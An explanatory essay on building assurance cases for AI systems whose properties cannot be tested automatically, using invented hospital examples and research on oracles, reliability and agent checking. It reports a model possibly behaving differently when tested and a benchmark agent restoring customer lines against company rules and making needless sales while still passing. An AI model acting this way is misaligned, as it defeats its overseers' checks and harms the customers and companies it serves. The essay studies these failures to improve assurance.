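# Assurance cases for AI systems whose required properties cannot be tested automatically

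## What an assurance case is and why some properties have no automatic test

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call the document a safety case, but the same form works for security, reliability or fairness. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the review of such documents, describes the usual structure as a top claim supported by narrower claims, with concrete evidence at the bottom. Makers of aircraft, trains, cars and medical equipment write assurance cases, and various regulators encourage them as a route to certification.

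The practice owes much to British safety regulation. Prescriptive standards specify a process, on the assumption that following it will produce a safe product. Many British standards leave the process largely open and require the developer to argue that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2010 that required makers of infusion pumps to submit safety cases. Typically the developer writes the case, people outside the writing team review it, and a regulator or responsible officer decides whether to accept it along with the remaining risk. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines an assurance claim as a statement in which the relevant stakeholders must have sufficient confidence, so an argument that convinces only the people who wrote it is not enough.

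### The parts of a case

An invented example will help explain the terms. A hospital wants to use a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to summarise recorded conversations in which seriously ill patients explain what treatment they would accept.

The top claim is that, on these wards, the summaries represent the patients' wishes faithfully. A claim is a statement that could be false. The hospital's engineers put two subclaims under it, that the summaries leave out no refusal of treatment and that they add no wish the patient did not voice. As evidence for the subclaim about refusals, two palliative-care nurses compared 400 summaries with the transcripts and found nothing missing. The warrant, which is the easiest part to leave unwritten, is the reason that evidence supports the subclaim. Here, the engineers drew the 400 at random from the wards in question,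 and nurses with this experience notice when a refusal is missing. The context is the setting the case covers, which is these wards, conversations in English, and this version of the model. An assumption is something the case takes as true without showing it, here that the transcripts are accurate. The argument is the whole chain of claims and warrants that leads from the evidence to the top claim.

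A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would invalidate a claim, a warrant or a piece of evidence. For example, the nurses may have read each summary before its transcript and then skimmed the transcript for what they expected to find. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that authors record each doubt with its rationale, underlying assumption and severity. It also proposes that they take particular care when they dismiss a doubt, so that a reviewer can audit the dismissal. The worry is that authors can fill a case with superficial doubts that inflate confidence.

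*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains how Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging cases, handles defeaters. The team gathers evidence to refute or sustain the defeater, and if it stands, the team has to change the argument or the system. Until the defeater is resolved, the affected claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. The hospital therefore has no support for its top claim until somebody finds out in which order the nurses read. If the hospital cannot remove a doubt, it may also accept it and record it as a residual doubt.

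### The test oracle problem

The hospital used nurses because it had no program that could do their job. A computer can run a test unattended only if something decides whether the output is correct, which testers call a test oracle. For a routine that sorts numbers, a simple oracle checks that no number is smaller than the one before it and that none is missing.

The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker described the general difficulty in her 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists to check its output, or if determining the correct output is possible in theory but too hard in practice. Her plainest example is a program written to find an unknown answer. People can run such a program, but they have no known answer to check its output against.

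Testers have found partial substitutes. One is a pseudo-oracle, a separately written program that meets the same specification. Testers feed both programs the same input and treat any disagreement as a sign of error. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) points out that this requires extra runs and that separate implementations can share the same errors. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson that gives good evidence of shared errors. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

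Metamorphic testing checks a relation between outputs instead of comparing each output with a known correct one. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (Seca, 2021) lists 21 such relations for learned systems, most of them based on simple changes to the data, such as reordering it or adding an uninformative attribute. The hospital could change a patient's name in a transcript and check that the wishes in the summary stay the same. A difference would reveal a fault, but agreement would be much weaker evidence that the summaries are correct, since the model might omit the same refusal both times.

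Machine learning makes Weyuker's difficulty worse. In ordinary software a person writes the rules, so testers can at least check the output against a specification. A learned model infers its rules from examples, and as Marijan and Gotlieb note, it may also give different outputs for the same input on different runs. In practice testers use the data as the oracle, but Seca objects that the data does not always represent the problem correctly.

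### Why an oracle may be missing

Several quite different obstacles hide behind the phrase "no automatic test", and more computing power helps with few of them.

Sometimes there is no agreed correct output. In Seca's example, a model must name the most salient object in a photograph of a bucket of oranges. Annotators could reasonably choose either "bucket" or "oranges", but the dataset holds only one label. A program that scores the model against that label therefore measures agreement with whoever chose it.

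When a required property is a contested or ethical concept, such as fairness, people disagree about what it means before they see any output. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in one group and 30 in the other would repay. A perfect predictor approves exactly those 60 and 30. This is fair in the sense that it makes no errors, but unfair in the sense that it approves one group at twice the rate of the other. Approving 45 from each group equalises the rates, but it refuses 15 people who would have repaid and lends to 15 who will not. A program can compute both error rates and approval rates, but people have to choose which measure of fairness to use.

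Other properties exist only in the whole system in use. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya et al., 2026) gives the example of co-existence, a product's ability to do its work while sharing resources with other products and without harming them. The team that builds the model cannot test this alone, because the other products are not there. Hazards can also appear in use without any component failing. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) discusses ISO/PAS 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers such hazards, and concludes from it that an algorithm can work as its developers trained it to but still not as they intended.

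No finite number of passed tests can prove that a system never does something, though a single counterexample can disprove it. For example, an attacker can often find a tiny change to a picture that makes an image classifier mislabel it, and Marijan and Gotlieb warn that failing to find such a picture does not show that none exists. The same problem applies to claims about a model's internal dispositions. The claim that a model has no tendency to deceive its users is about how it would behave in a great many situations, most of which no tester has staged.

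The last obstacle is that a system may behave differently when it is being tested, which undermines even a large and careful set of tests. In the famous case of Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed by American regulators in 2015, the engine software detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and switched on the full emissions controls, which it cut back on the road. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but regulators could learn very little from them about the cars in traffic. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a learned model can come to behave this way without anyone intending it if test inputs differ in any recognisable way from real ones. Passing the test then shows only how the model behaves under test.

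### Failures too rare to observe

Even with a perfect oracle and a cooperative system, some requirements can't be tested because they allow so few failures that the test would take too long. The classic example is civil aviation, where some safety-critical equipment must fail less than once in a billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, both of NASA's Langley Research Center, did the arithmetic for a slightly stricter target, a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to failure is

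μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours.

If n copies are tested at once and each one that fails is replaced with a fresh copy, the expected time until r failures is μ × r / n. Setting r to 1 gives the shortest possible test. The right-hand column below applies this formula to the aviation figure of one failure in a billion hours.

| Copies on test | Expected time to one failure, Butler and Finelli's target | Same, at one failure per billion hours |
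|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years | 114,155 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years | about 11,400 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years | about 1,140 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | about 11 years |

These figures understate the testing needed, because a test that stops at one failure has a large risk of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one. If a system fails on average once in a billion hours, the probability that it runs for T hours without failure is e^(−T/10⁹). To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is no higher than that, a tester must run the system without failure until this probability falls to 0.05. That takes about three billion hours, or some 342,000 years on one machine.

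In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion by asking how much failure-free operation a claim needs at a given level of confidence. In a Bayesian version of the calculation, a tester starts with no view about the failure rate (formally, a flat prior) and then observes T hours without a failure. The probability that the system survives a further t hours is T / (T + t). A billion failure-free hours therefore gives a 50% chance of surviving the next billion, and a thousand failure-free hours gives about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a further billion.

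Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to test whether one can avoid the wait by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. One program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to under 0.001 over the course of six bugs. On that trend, the program would reach their target once its developers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

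Speeding up the tests looks more promising, but it still requires an oracle. A system that receives one input a day needs far fewer test cases than a flight controller that receives ten a second. At a tenth of a second per test, Butler and Finelli's target takes only 1.32 years to reach. That still produces more than 400 million outputs, and they add that somebody must determine whether each one is correct. At a minute per output, this would take one person about 3,500 years of full-time work. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted.

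They also corrected other writers, who often credited them with claiming a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, beyond which nobody can demonstrate reliability. The level of reliability a tester can support depends on the system, the evidence available and the confidence required. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding level and elsewhere recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

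### What practitioners find hard to test

Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, published a quality model in February 2026 that adds a view from practice to these arguments from principle. A quality model is an agreed list of attributes against which developers specify and test a product. The researchers took 163 attributes from three international standards and two earlier studies, wrote each on a card, and sorted the cards into 80 groups. Four of the researchers then marked whether each group applied to the machine-learning component, the surrounding system, or both. The team kept the 44 groups that a developer could test on the component, and further rounds of merging and discussion left 30 attributes in seven categories.

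A survey in August and September 2025 received 22 complete responses from practitioners at a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation. When asked what they test or should test, respondents named accuracy far more often than anything else, in about 19 per cent of all answers. Of the 30 attributes they then rated for difficulty, the hardest to test was resistance (the ability to safeguard against malicious use), followed by resilience (maintaining acceptable service during technical problems), societal and ethical risk, interpretability and explainability. The easiest included resource use and response time, which a program can measure.

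The hardest properties on that list match the obstacles above fairly well. Resistance is a claim of absence, that no attack will succeed. Societal risk is contested, and much of it appears only once a system is in use. The definition of explainability requires explanations "in human terms", so a human has to judge whether an explanation succeeds.

Respondents also described problems with ground truth, the known correct answers that testers score against. One wrote that access to it is always a challenge, particularly for components built on language models. The best information often comes only when a user acts on an output or ignores it, and many organisations do not record that. Another respondent raised leakage, where test questions appear in the text a language model learned from. Nobody outside the developer knows what that text contains, so a tester can never rule leakage out.

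Lewis and colleagues name their small sample of 22 people as a threat to generalising. Participation was by invitation, each respondent accounts for four and a half percentage points, and more than half had no knowledge of quality attributes or had only read about them, so the order of neighbouring items on the list means little. The ratings record how hard testing seems to people, not how well it works. The researchers had also already removed every attribute they judged testable only at the level of the whole system, so the survey ranks difficulty among properties that had passed a filter for testability. The survey suggests that the difficulties are familiar to people who do the work, but it cannot show how common they are.

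### No automatic test is not no evidence

The lack of an automatic test does not mean that a property can't be investigated. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner, who taught software testing for many years, argues for defining an oracle as a tool that helps a person decide whether a program passed a test. Testers use oracles even though they can miss real failures or raise false alarms. By this definition, a nurse reading a transcript is also an oracle, though slower than a program and fallible in different ways. A second language model that grades the first is an oracle too.

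Hospital staff can watch the system at work, log every correction that a nurse makes, inspect how the developer built the model, and look for conversations unlike any the system has handled before. They can also check a sample of summaries. If the nurses' 400 summaries were a fair sample and the nurses missed nothing, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one summary in 130 omits a refusal. Whether that rate is low enough depends on the consequences for patients. If the requirement had been one in a million, the same 400 summaries would have provided almost no evidence that the system met it.

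When people can't get the evidence a claim needs, they are tempted to use the evidence they can get instead. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in DO-178B, the aviation software guidance of the time. They paraphrased it as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that in practice, certifying the software by some other, insufficient method. Some readers called this paraphrase a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini thought it would be more candid to deploy the system while admitting that confidence in it was limited, to keep it out of service, or to set a less stringent requirement at first and defend that as a social and political decision about acceptable risk.

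## Stating the claim so that evidence can count for or against it

If a requirement isn't written down precisely, it is easy to swap it for a weaker one without anyone noticing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template arguments for autonomous vehicles at the consultancy Adelard, observe that the top claims people want to make, such as "the system is adequately safe", tend to be too vague for evidence to support or refute. The developer can always respond to a bad result by saying that "adequately safe" never ruled it out.

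The international standard on assurance sets a stricter test. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2019) defines a claim as a true-false statement that some "unambiguously defined property" stays within limits, with limited uncertainty, for a stated time and under stated conditions. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), which replaced that edition last December, adds a note that assurance is by definition about a claim. Examples in the part on assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), include the claims that a memory board fails less than once in a thousand years and that a safety panel considers all hazards appropriately managed. The second claim is also true or false, but it is about the panel and would remain true if the panel were wrong.

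*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a top claim for a language model. The claim is that a company's coding agent, including any updates, has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. It specifies a system, a probability and a period. A reader still needs a definition of unacceptable harm to know what would refute the claim, which also covers updates that nobody has written yet.

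### From a requirement to a claim

Another invented hospital wants a language model to draft its discharge summaries. A discharge summary gives the next clinician, often the family doctor, the test results, diagnoses, treatment and follow-up from a patient's stay. Clinicians usually write it by searching the patient's electronic record. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, which describes a language-model system for drafting these summaries at a London hospital trust, reports that about 80 per cent of the record is free text. In the invented hospital, a doctor edits and signs each draft before it is sent. The requirement is that each draft omits nothing the next clinician needs to treat the patient safely.

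Everyone at the hospital agrees with this, but two doctors could read the same draft and disagree about whether it complies. The hospital therefore has to define the property first. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* offers a starting point by defining an omission as the absence of clinically salient information that was in the reference text and that safe and effective care requires. The hospital then has to choose a reference. If it chooses summaries written by physicians, it will never count as an omission anything that the physicians also left out.

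*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports six omissions in 50 drafts. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. The researchers concluded that the items probably mattered little, but physicians may also share blind spots. If all six omissions count, up to 12 per cent of the drafts failed, and if the researchers are right, perhaps none did. The hospital decides to compare each draft with the whole record as it stood when the model ran. It counts an item as needed if leaving it out could lead the next clinician to give a harmful treatment, or withhold a necessary one, within 30 days.

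Identifying the system takes more than naming the model, because the same model will leave out different things if it has another prompt or cannot search the pharmacy records. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) defines a deployment as the combination of the model with its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, which includes the users and the mix of tasks. Changing any of these may change what the system does. The hospital records a version number for each component it controls and describes the environment as adult medical wards, with notes in English and patients going home or to a care home.

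The people affected are the patients, the clinicians who receive the summaries and the doctors who sign them. Listing them matters because an average can hide a group that fares badly. Suppose patients on ten or more medicines make up 5 per cent of discharges. If all the omissions fell on them, an overall omission rate of 1 in 200 would mean a rate of 1 in 10 for these patients. The hospital therefore gives this group its own limit.

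Next the hospital needs an acceptance criterion, the result it will treat as good enough. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend stating a threshold of acceptability as clearly as possible, because nobody can guarantee that a learned system always meets its requirements. They add that setting one takes expertise in both risk and machine learning. The hospital's clinical safety board chooses 1 draft in 200 rather than zero omissions, which no sample can establish. The board has to defend 1 in 200 as a judgement about acceptable risk, because no calculation produces it.

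The board could have chosen a comparison instead. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates absolute claims, that a system is acceptably safe for a purpose, from marginal claims, that it is at least as safe as a comparator. A marginal claim seems natural here because physicians make omissions too, but a system can meet it while sharing the comparator's faults, and whether it holds depends on which quantity the hospital compares. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital scored 292 pairs of summaries without knowing whether a physician or the model had written each one. The model's summaries scored lower for completeness (4.5 against 5 out of 5), about the same for correctness and higher for conciseness. The total scores did not differ, so the model is no worse than the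 physicians overall, but it is worse on completeness, which is what the discharge requirement is about.

The last element is the period of validity. The hospital chooses six months, or until any listed component changes, if that comes sooner.

| Element | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Property | The draft omits no item that was in the record when the model ran and that the next clinician needs for safe treatment over 30 days |
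| System | This version of the model, settings, prompt, discharge policy and record-search tool, with read-only access to notes, results and prescriptions |
| Setting | Adult medical wards, notes in English, discharge to home or a care home |
| People affected | Patients, receiving clinicians and signing doctors, with a separate limit for patients on ten or more medicines |
| Acceptance criterion | Fewer than 1 draft in 200 fails, and fewer than 1 in 100 for patients on ten or more medicines, each at 95 per cent confidence |
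| Period | November 2026 to April 2027, or until a listed component changes |

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) uses a similar checklist, and its first question is which decision the case is meant to support. For the tool discussed here, that decision is whether to switch it on for these wards.

The hospital can now say in advance what would count against the claim. Suppose clinicians check 598 randomly chosen drafts against the records. If they find no omissions, the overall limit holds at 95 per cent confidence. If they find seven or more, the true rate is above the limit with the same confidence. A result from one to six would not establish either conclusion. To tolerate one omission, the hospital needs about 950 drafts, and it has to fix that number before anyone starts reading.

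### Dividing the requirement

A program can check part of this requirement. The hospital stores prescriptions, allergies, outstanding tests and booked appointments as coded entries, and the program can look for each one in the draft. But it checks only whether the draft mentions each entry, and the next clinician needs more than that. A draft that lists warfarin, a blood thinner, among the patient's medicines would pass even if the doctors had stopped the drug because of bleeding.

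Other parts need a clinician's judgement, mainly because of the free text. A nurse may have written that the patient coughs when drinking thin fluids, or that his daughter can no longer lift him. Whether the next clinician needs to know this depends on the patient, so it can't be determined from a list of coded fields.

The rest depends on how staff use the drafts. If a doctor types up a decision an hour after the model has run, the draft cannot include it. The board also set its limit of 1 in 200 by assuming that the doctors who sign the summaries would restore at least half of the missing items, so that no more than 1 summary in 400 would go out incomplete. That assumption needs its own evidence, and the emergency-department study provides a little. One of its 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced of the six physicians removed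 the error. One error and six physicians are far too few to estimate a rate, and an invented splint is probably easier to notice than a missing sentence.

The hospital therefore puts these subclaims under its top claim:

- Every coded prescription, allergy, outstanding test and appointment appears in the draft.
- The draft includes whatever else in the record the next clinician needs, in a form that does not mislead.
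- Staff enter decisions before the model runs, and signing doctors restore at least half of any missing items.

### The proxy gap

People who can't measure a property usually measure something close to it. *MLTEing Models* (Maffey, Cruickshank et al., 2023) describes a tool that separates the property from the measurement. Developers and system owners first negotiate the properties they want, which can stay abstract. Developers then write measurements related to each property, and separate code, called a validator, compares each result with an acceptable range. The tool can't determine whether a measurement is a good stand-in for its property.

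For generated text, a common proxy measure is ROUGE-L, which scores a text by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference text. Suppose a reference summary of 400 words contains the ten words "Warfarin stopped because of bleeding; do not restart before review". A draft that copies everything except those words matches 97.5 per cent of the reference, but the omission could kill the patient. A complete paraphrase would score much lower. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* uses the score more cautiously, taking low scores, among other signals, to pick out discharge instructions for people to read. It does not estimate how common the errors were, because such errors are hard to label reliably. A search among low scores will still miss the warfarin draft, because that draft scores highly.

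A case should state this gap as a claim that a reviewer can challenge. In the templates of Bloomfield and colleagues, whenever the argument replaces "the system has property P" with "the system meets requirements R", the author has to add a warrant, which they call a side claim, that R captures P. To support it, the author has to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. The hospital's warrant would be that a draft containing every coded item omits nothing the next clinician needs. This is plainly false, and writing it out lets the hospital see that it needs the other subclaims.

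Huang puts the same point as an inequality. Let V be the event that a draft omits a needed item, F the event that the proxy measure fails the draft, and B the event that the draft omits a needed item and the proxy passes it. Every omission is either one the proxy catches or one it passes, so

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(B).

Evidence about F alone cannot bound P(V). The proxy could pass every draft even though every draft omits something, in which case P(F) is 0 and P(V) is 1. Running the proxy on more drafts does not help, because that gives no evidence about B.

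Suppose the hospital's program rejects at most 1 draft in 500. The limit of 1 in 200 then allows 3 drafts in 1,000 to pass the program and still omit something. To show that such drafts are that rare, with 95 per cent confidence that both bounds hold, clinicians would have to read about 1,230 drafts and find none that pass the program but omit something. Without the program, they could support the top claim directly by reading 598 drafts and finding no omissions, so using the program for measurement saves no reading. The program is more useful as a filter that sends back every draft it rejects. Clinicians then sample the drafts that get through, and the claim has to name the filter as part of the system.

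### What a checker can decide

Huang's paper covers methods for checking agents, which are language models that take actions through tools. One of its results is a condition for when a checking method can give an exact verdict. For a run x (one complete record of the agent at work), f(x) is the true verdict and q(x) is the part of the run that the checker observes. A rule h that gives the correct verdict from what the checker observes, so that f(x) = h(q(x)) for every run, exists if and only if any two runs with the same observed part have the same true verdict.

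If two runs look identical but only one complies, a checker h must give both the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. If no such pair exists, h can give each observation the verdict shared by all the runs that produce it.

Two patients could have identical drafts and identical coded entries, while only one has free-text notes that mention a violent reaction to penicillin. No program that reads only the draft and the coded entries can be right about both patients. Giving the program the notes removes this obstacle, but Huang points out that the result shows only that a correct rule exists, and there may be no known way to compute it. Likewise, the information needed for the hospital's second subclaim is in the record, but people still have to judge it.

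The result also explains why the hospital's claim is worded "omits no allergy in the record" and not "omits no allergy the patient has." A checker with the record can in principle decide the first property, but no checker of records can decide the second, because it depends on facts that may not be in the record.

A checker's timing also limits what it can enforce. A gate, which inspects each action before the agent carries it out, can block a forbidden action but can't make a required one happen. The hospital's software could block the release of a draft with no allergy section, but it couldn't make a doctor read the draft carefully.

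### Huang's ledger

The next step is to track what the evidence has shown, which Huang does with a ledger of obligations. Each obligation is a requirement on a named deployment, with a condition for when it applies and a contract that specifies what evidence would satisfy it. An exact contract is satisfied if the requirement holds on every run, under stated assumptions. A risk contract is satisfied if the probability of a violation stays below a limit, at a stated confidence, for a named distribution of runs. A suite contract is satisfied if a named set of test runs exercises the requirement often enough and contains no violation. Huang notes that a suite contract records a test result and does not establish compliance.

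Each obligation then has one of three statuses. It is established if evidence of the right type, for the right deployment, meets the contract. It is addressed but not established if an available method could supply such evidence but has not done so, perhaps because nobody has run the method or because it found a violation. It is unaddressed if no available method could supply such evidence. An ordinary test report tends to omit unaddressed obligations because there is no result to report.

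Huang tried the ledger on 456 recorded runs from τ²-bench, four attempts at each of 114 tasks. In this public benchmark, an agent handles customer service for a telephone company. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and a second language model played the customer. Under the benchmark's own scoring, 231 runs failed. Huang then added three methods in turn.

| Method | What it judges | Runs flagged | Flagged by any method so far | Still unflagged |
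|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scoring | Whether the run reached the expected outcome | 231 | 231 | 225 |
| Rule checker | Whether the run broke any of 19 company rules | 338 | 391 | 65 |
| Support check | Whether the agent's own information supported certain claims and purchases | 117 | 401 | 55 |
| Early-warning monitor | Whether the run resembled runs that the benchmark failed | 183 | 407 | 49 |

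Individual runs show why the totals kept rising. In one, the agent retrieved a record showing that a customer's contract had ended but restored the line anyway, against company rules. The run still got full marks because the agent handed the customer over to a human, which was all the benchmark required. The agent broke the rule against restoring such lines in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and 22 of those 30 runs passed the benchmark.

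In another run, the agent looked up a customer's data use, found that 8.7 of 15 gigabytes had been used, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them another gigabyte for two dollars. The rule checker found no violation because the relevant rule was "check usage before refuelling", and the agent had checked. The agent followed that rule in all 181 runs where it applied, so the rule counts as established on the test set, even though in this run it didn't achieve its purpose, which was presumably to prevent needless sales. If the rule had instead banned selling more data to customers who still had some left, the checker would have flagged the sale.

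The monitor shows the risk of relying on a proxy. Huang trained it on the benchmark's verdicts, and it caught 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark marked as failures but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. Its agreement with the benchmark adds little confidence in either, because both depend on the same labels.

Huang also replayed the 30 restorations through a gate, which refused every one. The replay flagged no new runs, but it supports a stronger claim about a deployment with the gate. There, the ban on restoring a line after a record of an ended contract holds exactly, provided that every restoration request passes through the gate and the gate keeps the earlier records. The original deployment still does not meet the ban. The ledger has a separate entry for each deployment because evidence about one does not carry over to the other.

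### Why an unflagged run is no evidence of compliance

None of the four methods flagged the remaining 49 runs, but this is evidence only against failures that the methods would have flagged. Whenever an agent restored a forbidden line, the monitor either raised no alarm or would have raised one only for other reasons, so the absence of an alarm is not evidence that no line was restored. All four methods will pass a run that fails in a way none of them looks for. Huang gives the example of an agent that receives only true facts, which someone has selected to mislead it. The agent makes a bad decision without breaking any rule.

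The inference is risky because the rule checker found at least one broken rule in 160 of the benchmark's 225 passes. Another method might also find failures in the last 49, but finding out would require an independent audit or a check for some other kind of failure.

The figure of 407 is not a failure rate either, because a flag from the monitor is only an alarm and an action without support can turn out to be right. Huang also left out a formatting rule that would have made almost every run count as a failure, since the agent broke it in 452 of the 456 runs. The twenty rules are one reading of one company's policy, the support check and the monitor are simplified stand-ins for published methods, and the experiment covers one configuration in one domain. The results are good evidence that different methods find different failures, but weak evidence about how often agents fail elsewhere.

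Even a perfect record on one rule supports a weaker claim than it seems to. The agent never made more than one tool call per message in 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the violation rate would be below 0.66 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But four attempts at the same task are likely to have the same result, so Huang counts 114 tasks instead, and the bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/114), or about 2.6 per cent. The hospital would make the same mistake if it counted four drafts for one patient as four patients.

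Before it has collected any evidence, the hospital's own ledger might begin like this.

| Obligation | Contract | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every coded item appears in each released draft | Exact, with the filter in place | Addressed, not established: nobody has yet verified the program or shown that every draft passes through it |
| Fewer than 1 released draft in 200 omits a needed item | Risk | Addressed, not established: clinicians have a sampling plan but have read nothing |
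| Signing doctors restore at least half of missing items | Risk | Unaddressed: edit logs show what doctors added, not what they failed to add |
| The draft includes allergies that nobody recorded | Any | Unaddressed, and outside the top claim |

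## How the argument is structured

The ledger lists what the hospital has to show, and the argument gives the reasons those results together would make the hospital's top claim true. Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram so that a reviewer can point to the exact step they doubt.

### Two notations

In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, a claim is a "goal". A "strategy" describes how the author divides a goal into smaller ones, and a "solution" refers to an item of evidence. Separate symbols hold context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal not yet developed. A large case can have several modules, and an "away goal" in one module stands for a claim that another module supports.

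Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), which the consultancy Adelard developed, has three main symbols. An argument node connects a claim to the subclaims or evidence that support it. The node holds the warrant, which is the reason they support the claim, and authors attach side claims to the node.

| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal | Claim |
| Warrant | Strategy, sometimes with a justification | Argument node, often with a side claim |
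| Evidence | Solution | Evidence |
| Setting | Context symbol | Wording of the claim, or a side claim |
| Unfinished branch | Diamond under the goal | No standard symbol |

GSN makes the context and the unfinished branches of an argument easy to see. It is weaker on the warrant. A strategy such as "argue over each type of missing item" describes how the author split the claim but gives no reason to think the types cover everything. CAE has a place for that reason, but authors can leave it out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published CAE case in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.

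A neat diagram can also hide a bad argument. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, warned that a diagram whose top goal is "the aircraft is acceptably safe" can lead the people drawing it to conclude what they had already assumed.

### Splitting by hazard

Safety engineers most often split a claim by hazard. They list the ways the system could contribute to harm and argue that they have dealt with each one. The warrant is that the list is complete and that dealing with the hazards separately also deals with them together. For k listed hazards,

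P(harm) ≤ P(hazard 1) + … + P(hazard k) + P(any unlisted hazard).

Suppose the hospital lists five ways for a draft to omit something and shows that each affects fewer than 1 draft in 1,000. Together they affect fewer than 1 draft in 200, but the last term is still unknown. The hazards may also interact. If engineers make the drafts longer to prevent omissions, doctors may read them less carefully.

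According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, AI developers cannot feasibly list every hazard in advance, because they discover what a model can do only after training it. The paper's pattern for this situation limits the claim to a named context and set of controls. When testers find a new hazard, the team explains its cause, adds a mitigation and shows that the hazard's remaining rate is below a limit. The argument depends heavily on the explanation, because if the team has the cause wrong, the mitigation may prevent only the examples they tested.

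### Splitting by ethical principle

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) starts from a broader claim than safety, because people can have good reason to object to a system that injures nobody. The claim is that the use of a system is ethically acceptable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The pattern, called PRAISE, splits this claim using four principles from medical ethics: do good, do no unjustified harm, respect human autonomy, and be just. Transparency supports all four, because people need information to judge the claims made under them.

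The justice argument sits directly under the top claim, and the arguments about benefit, harm and autonomy support it. Each gives the justice argument a claim and a table. The benefit argument has to show that named groups benefit, and its table records who gains what. The harm argument has to show that the developers have managed each hazard, and its table records the risk that remains for each group. The autonomy argument covers manipulation, deception, consent and the ability to stop the system, and its table records the remaining constraints. A shortened version of the combined tables might look like this for the paper's example, a robo-taxi service in a city centre.

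| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier and cheaper travel | Injury, loss of privacy | May be unable to take over |
| Pedestrians | Safer streets, cleaner air | Injury, filming by the cars | Cannot easily opt out |
| Local taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | Must share the road with the cars |
| Operator | Revenue | Legal and financial loss | None |

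A team could argue that it has managed every risk in this table and still treat the taxi drivers unfairly, because they bear a risk and get nothing for it. The justice argument addresses this unfairness. The team must first ensure that nobody bears a risk without benefiting, for example by paying for the drivers' retraining. If it cannot, the paper provisionally assumes that deployment would be unacceptable. The team then checks that the service does not entrench existing inequalities, as it might by excluding disabled passengers. Finally, specialists and the people affected, or their representatives, repeatedly compare their intuitions, ethical principles and practical constraints until everyone can endorse the distribution of benefits and risks.

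The justice argument is only as accurate as the tables it uses. If the harm argument had left out the taxi drivers, the group would have approved a distribution that didn't match the real one. The tables are also hard to fill in because, as Porter and colleagues acknowledge, there are no settled ways to measure psychological harm, non-financial benefits or constraints on autonomy.

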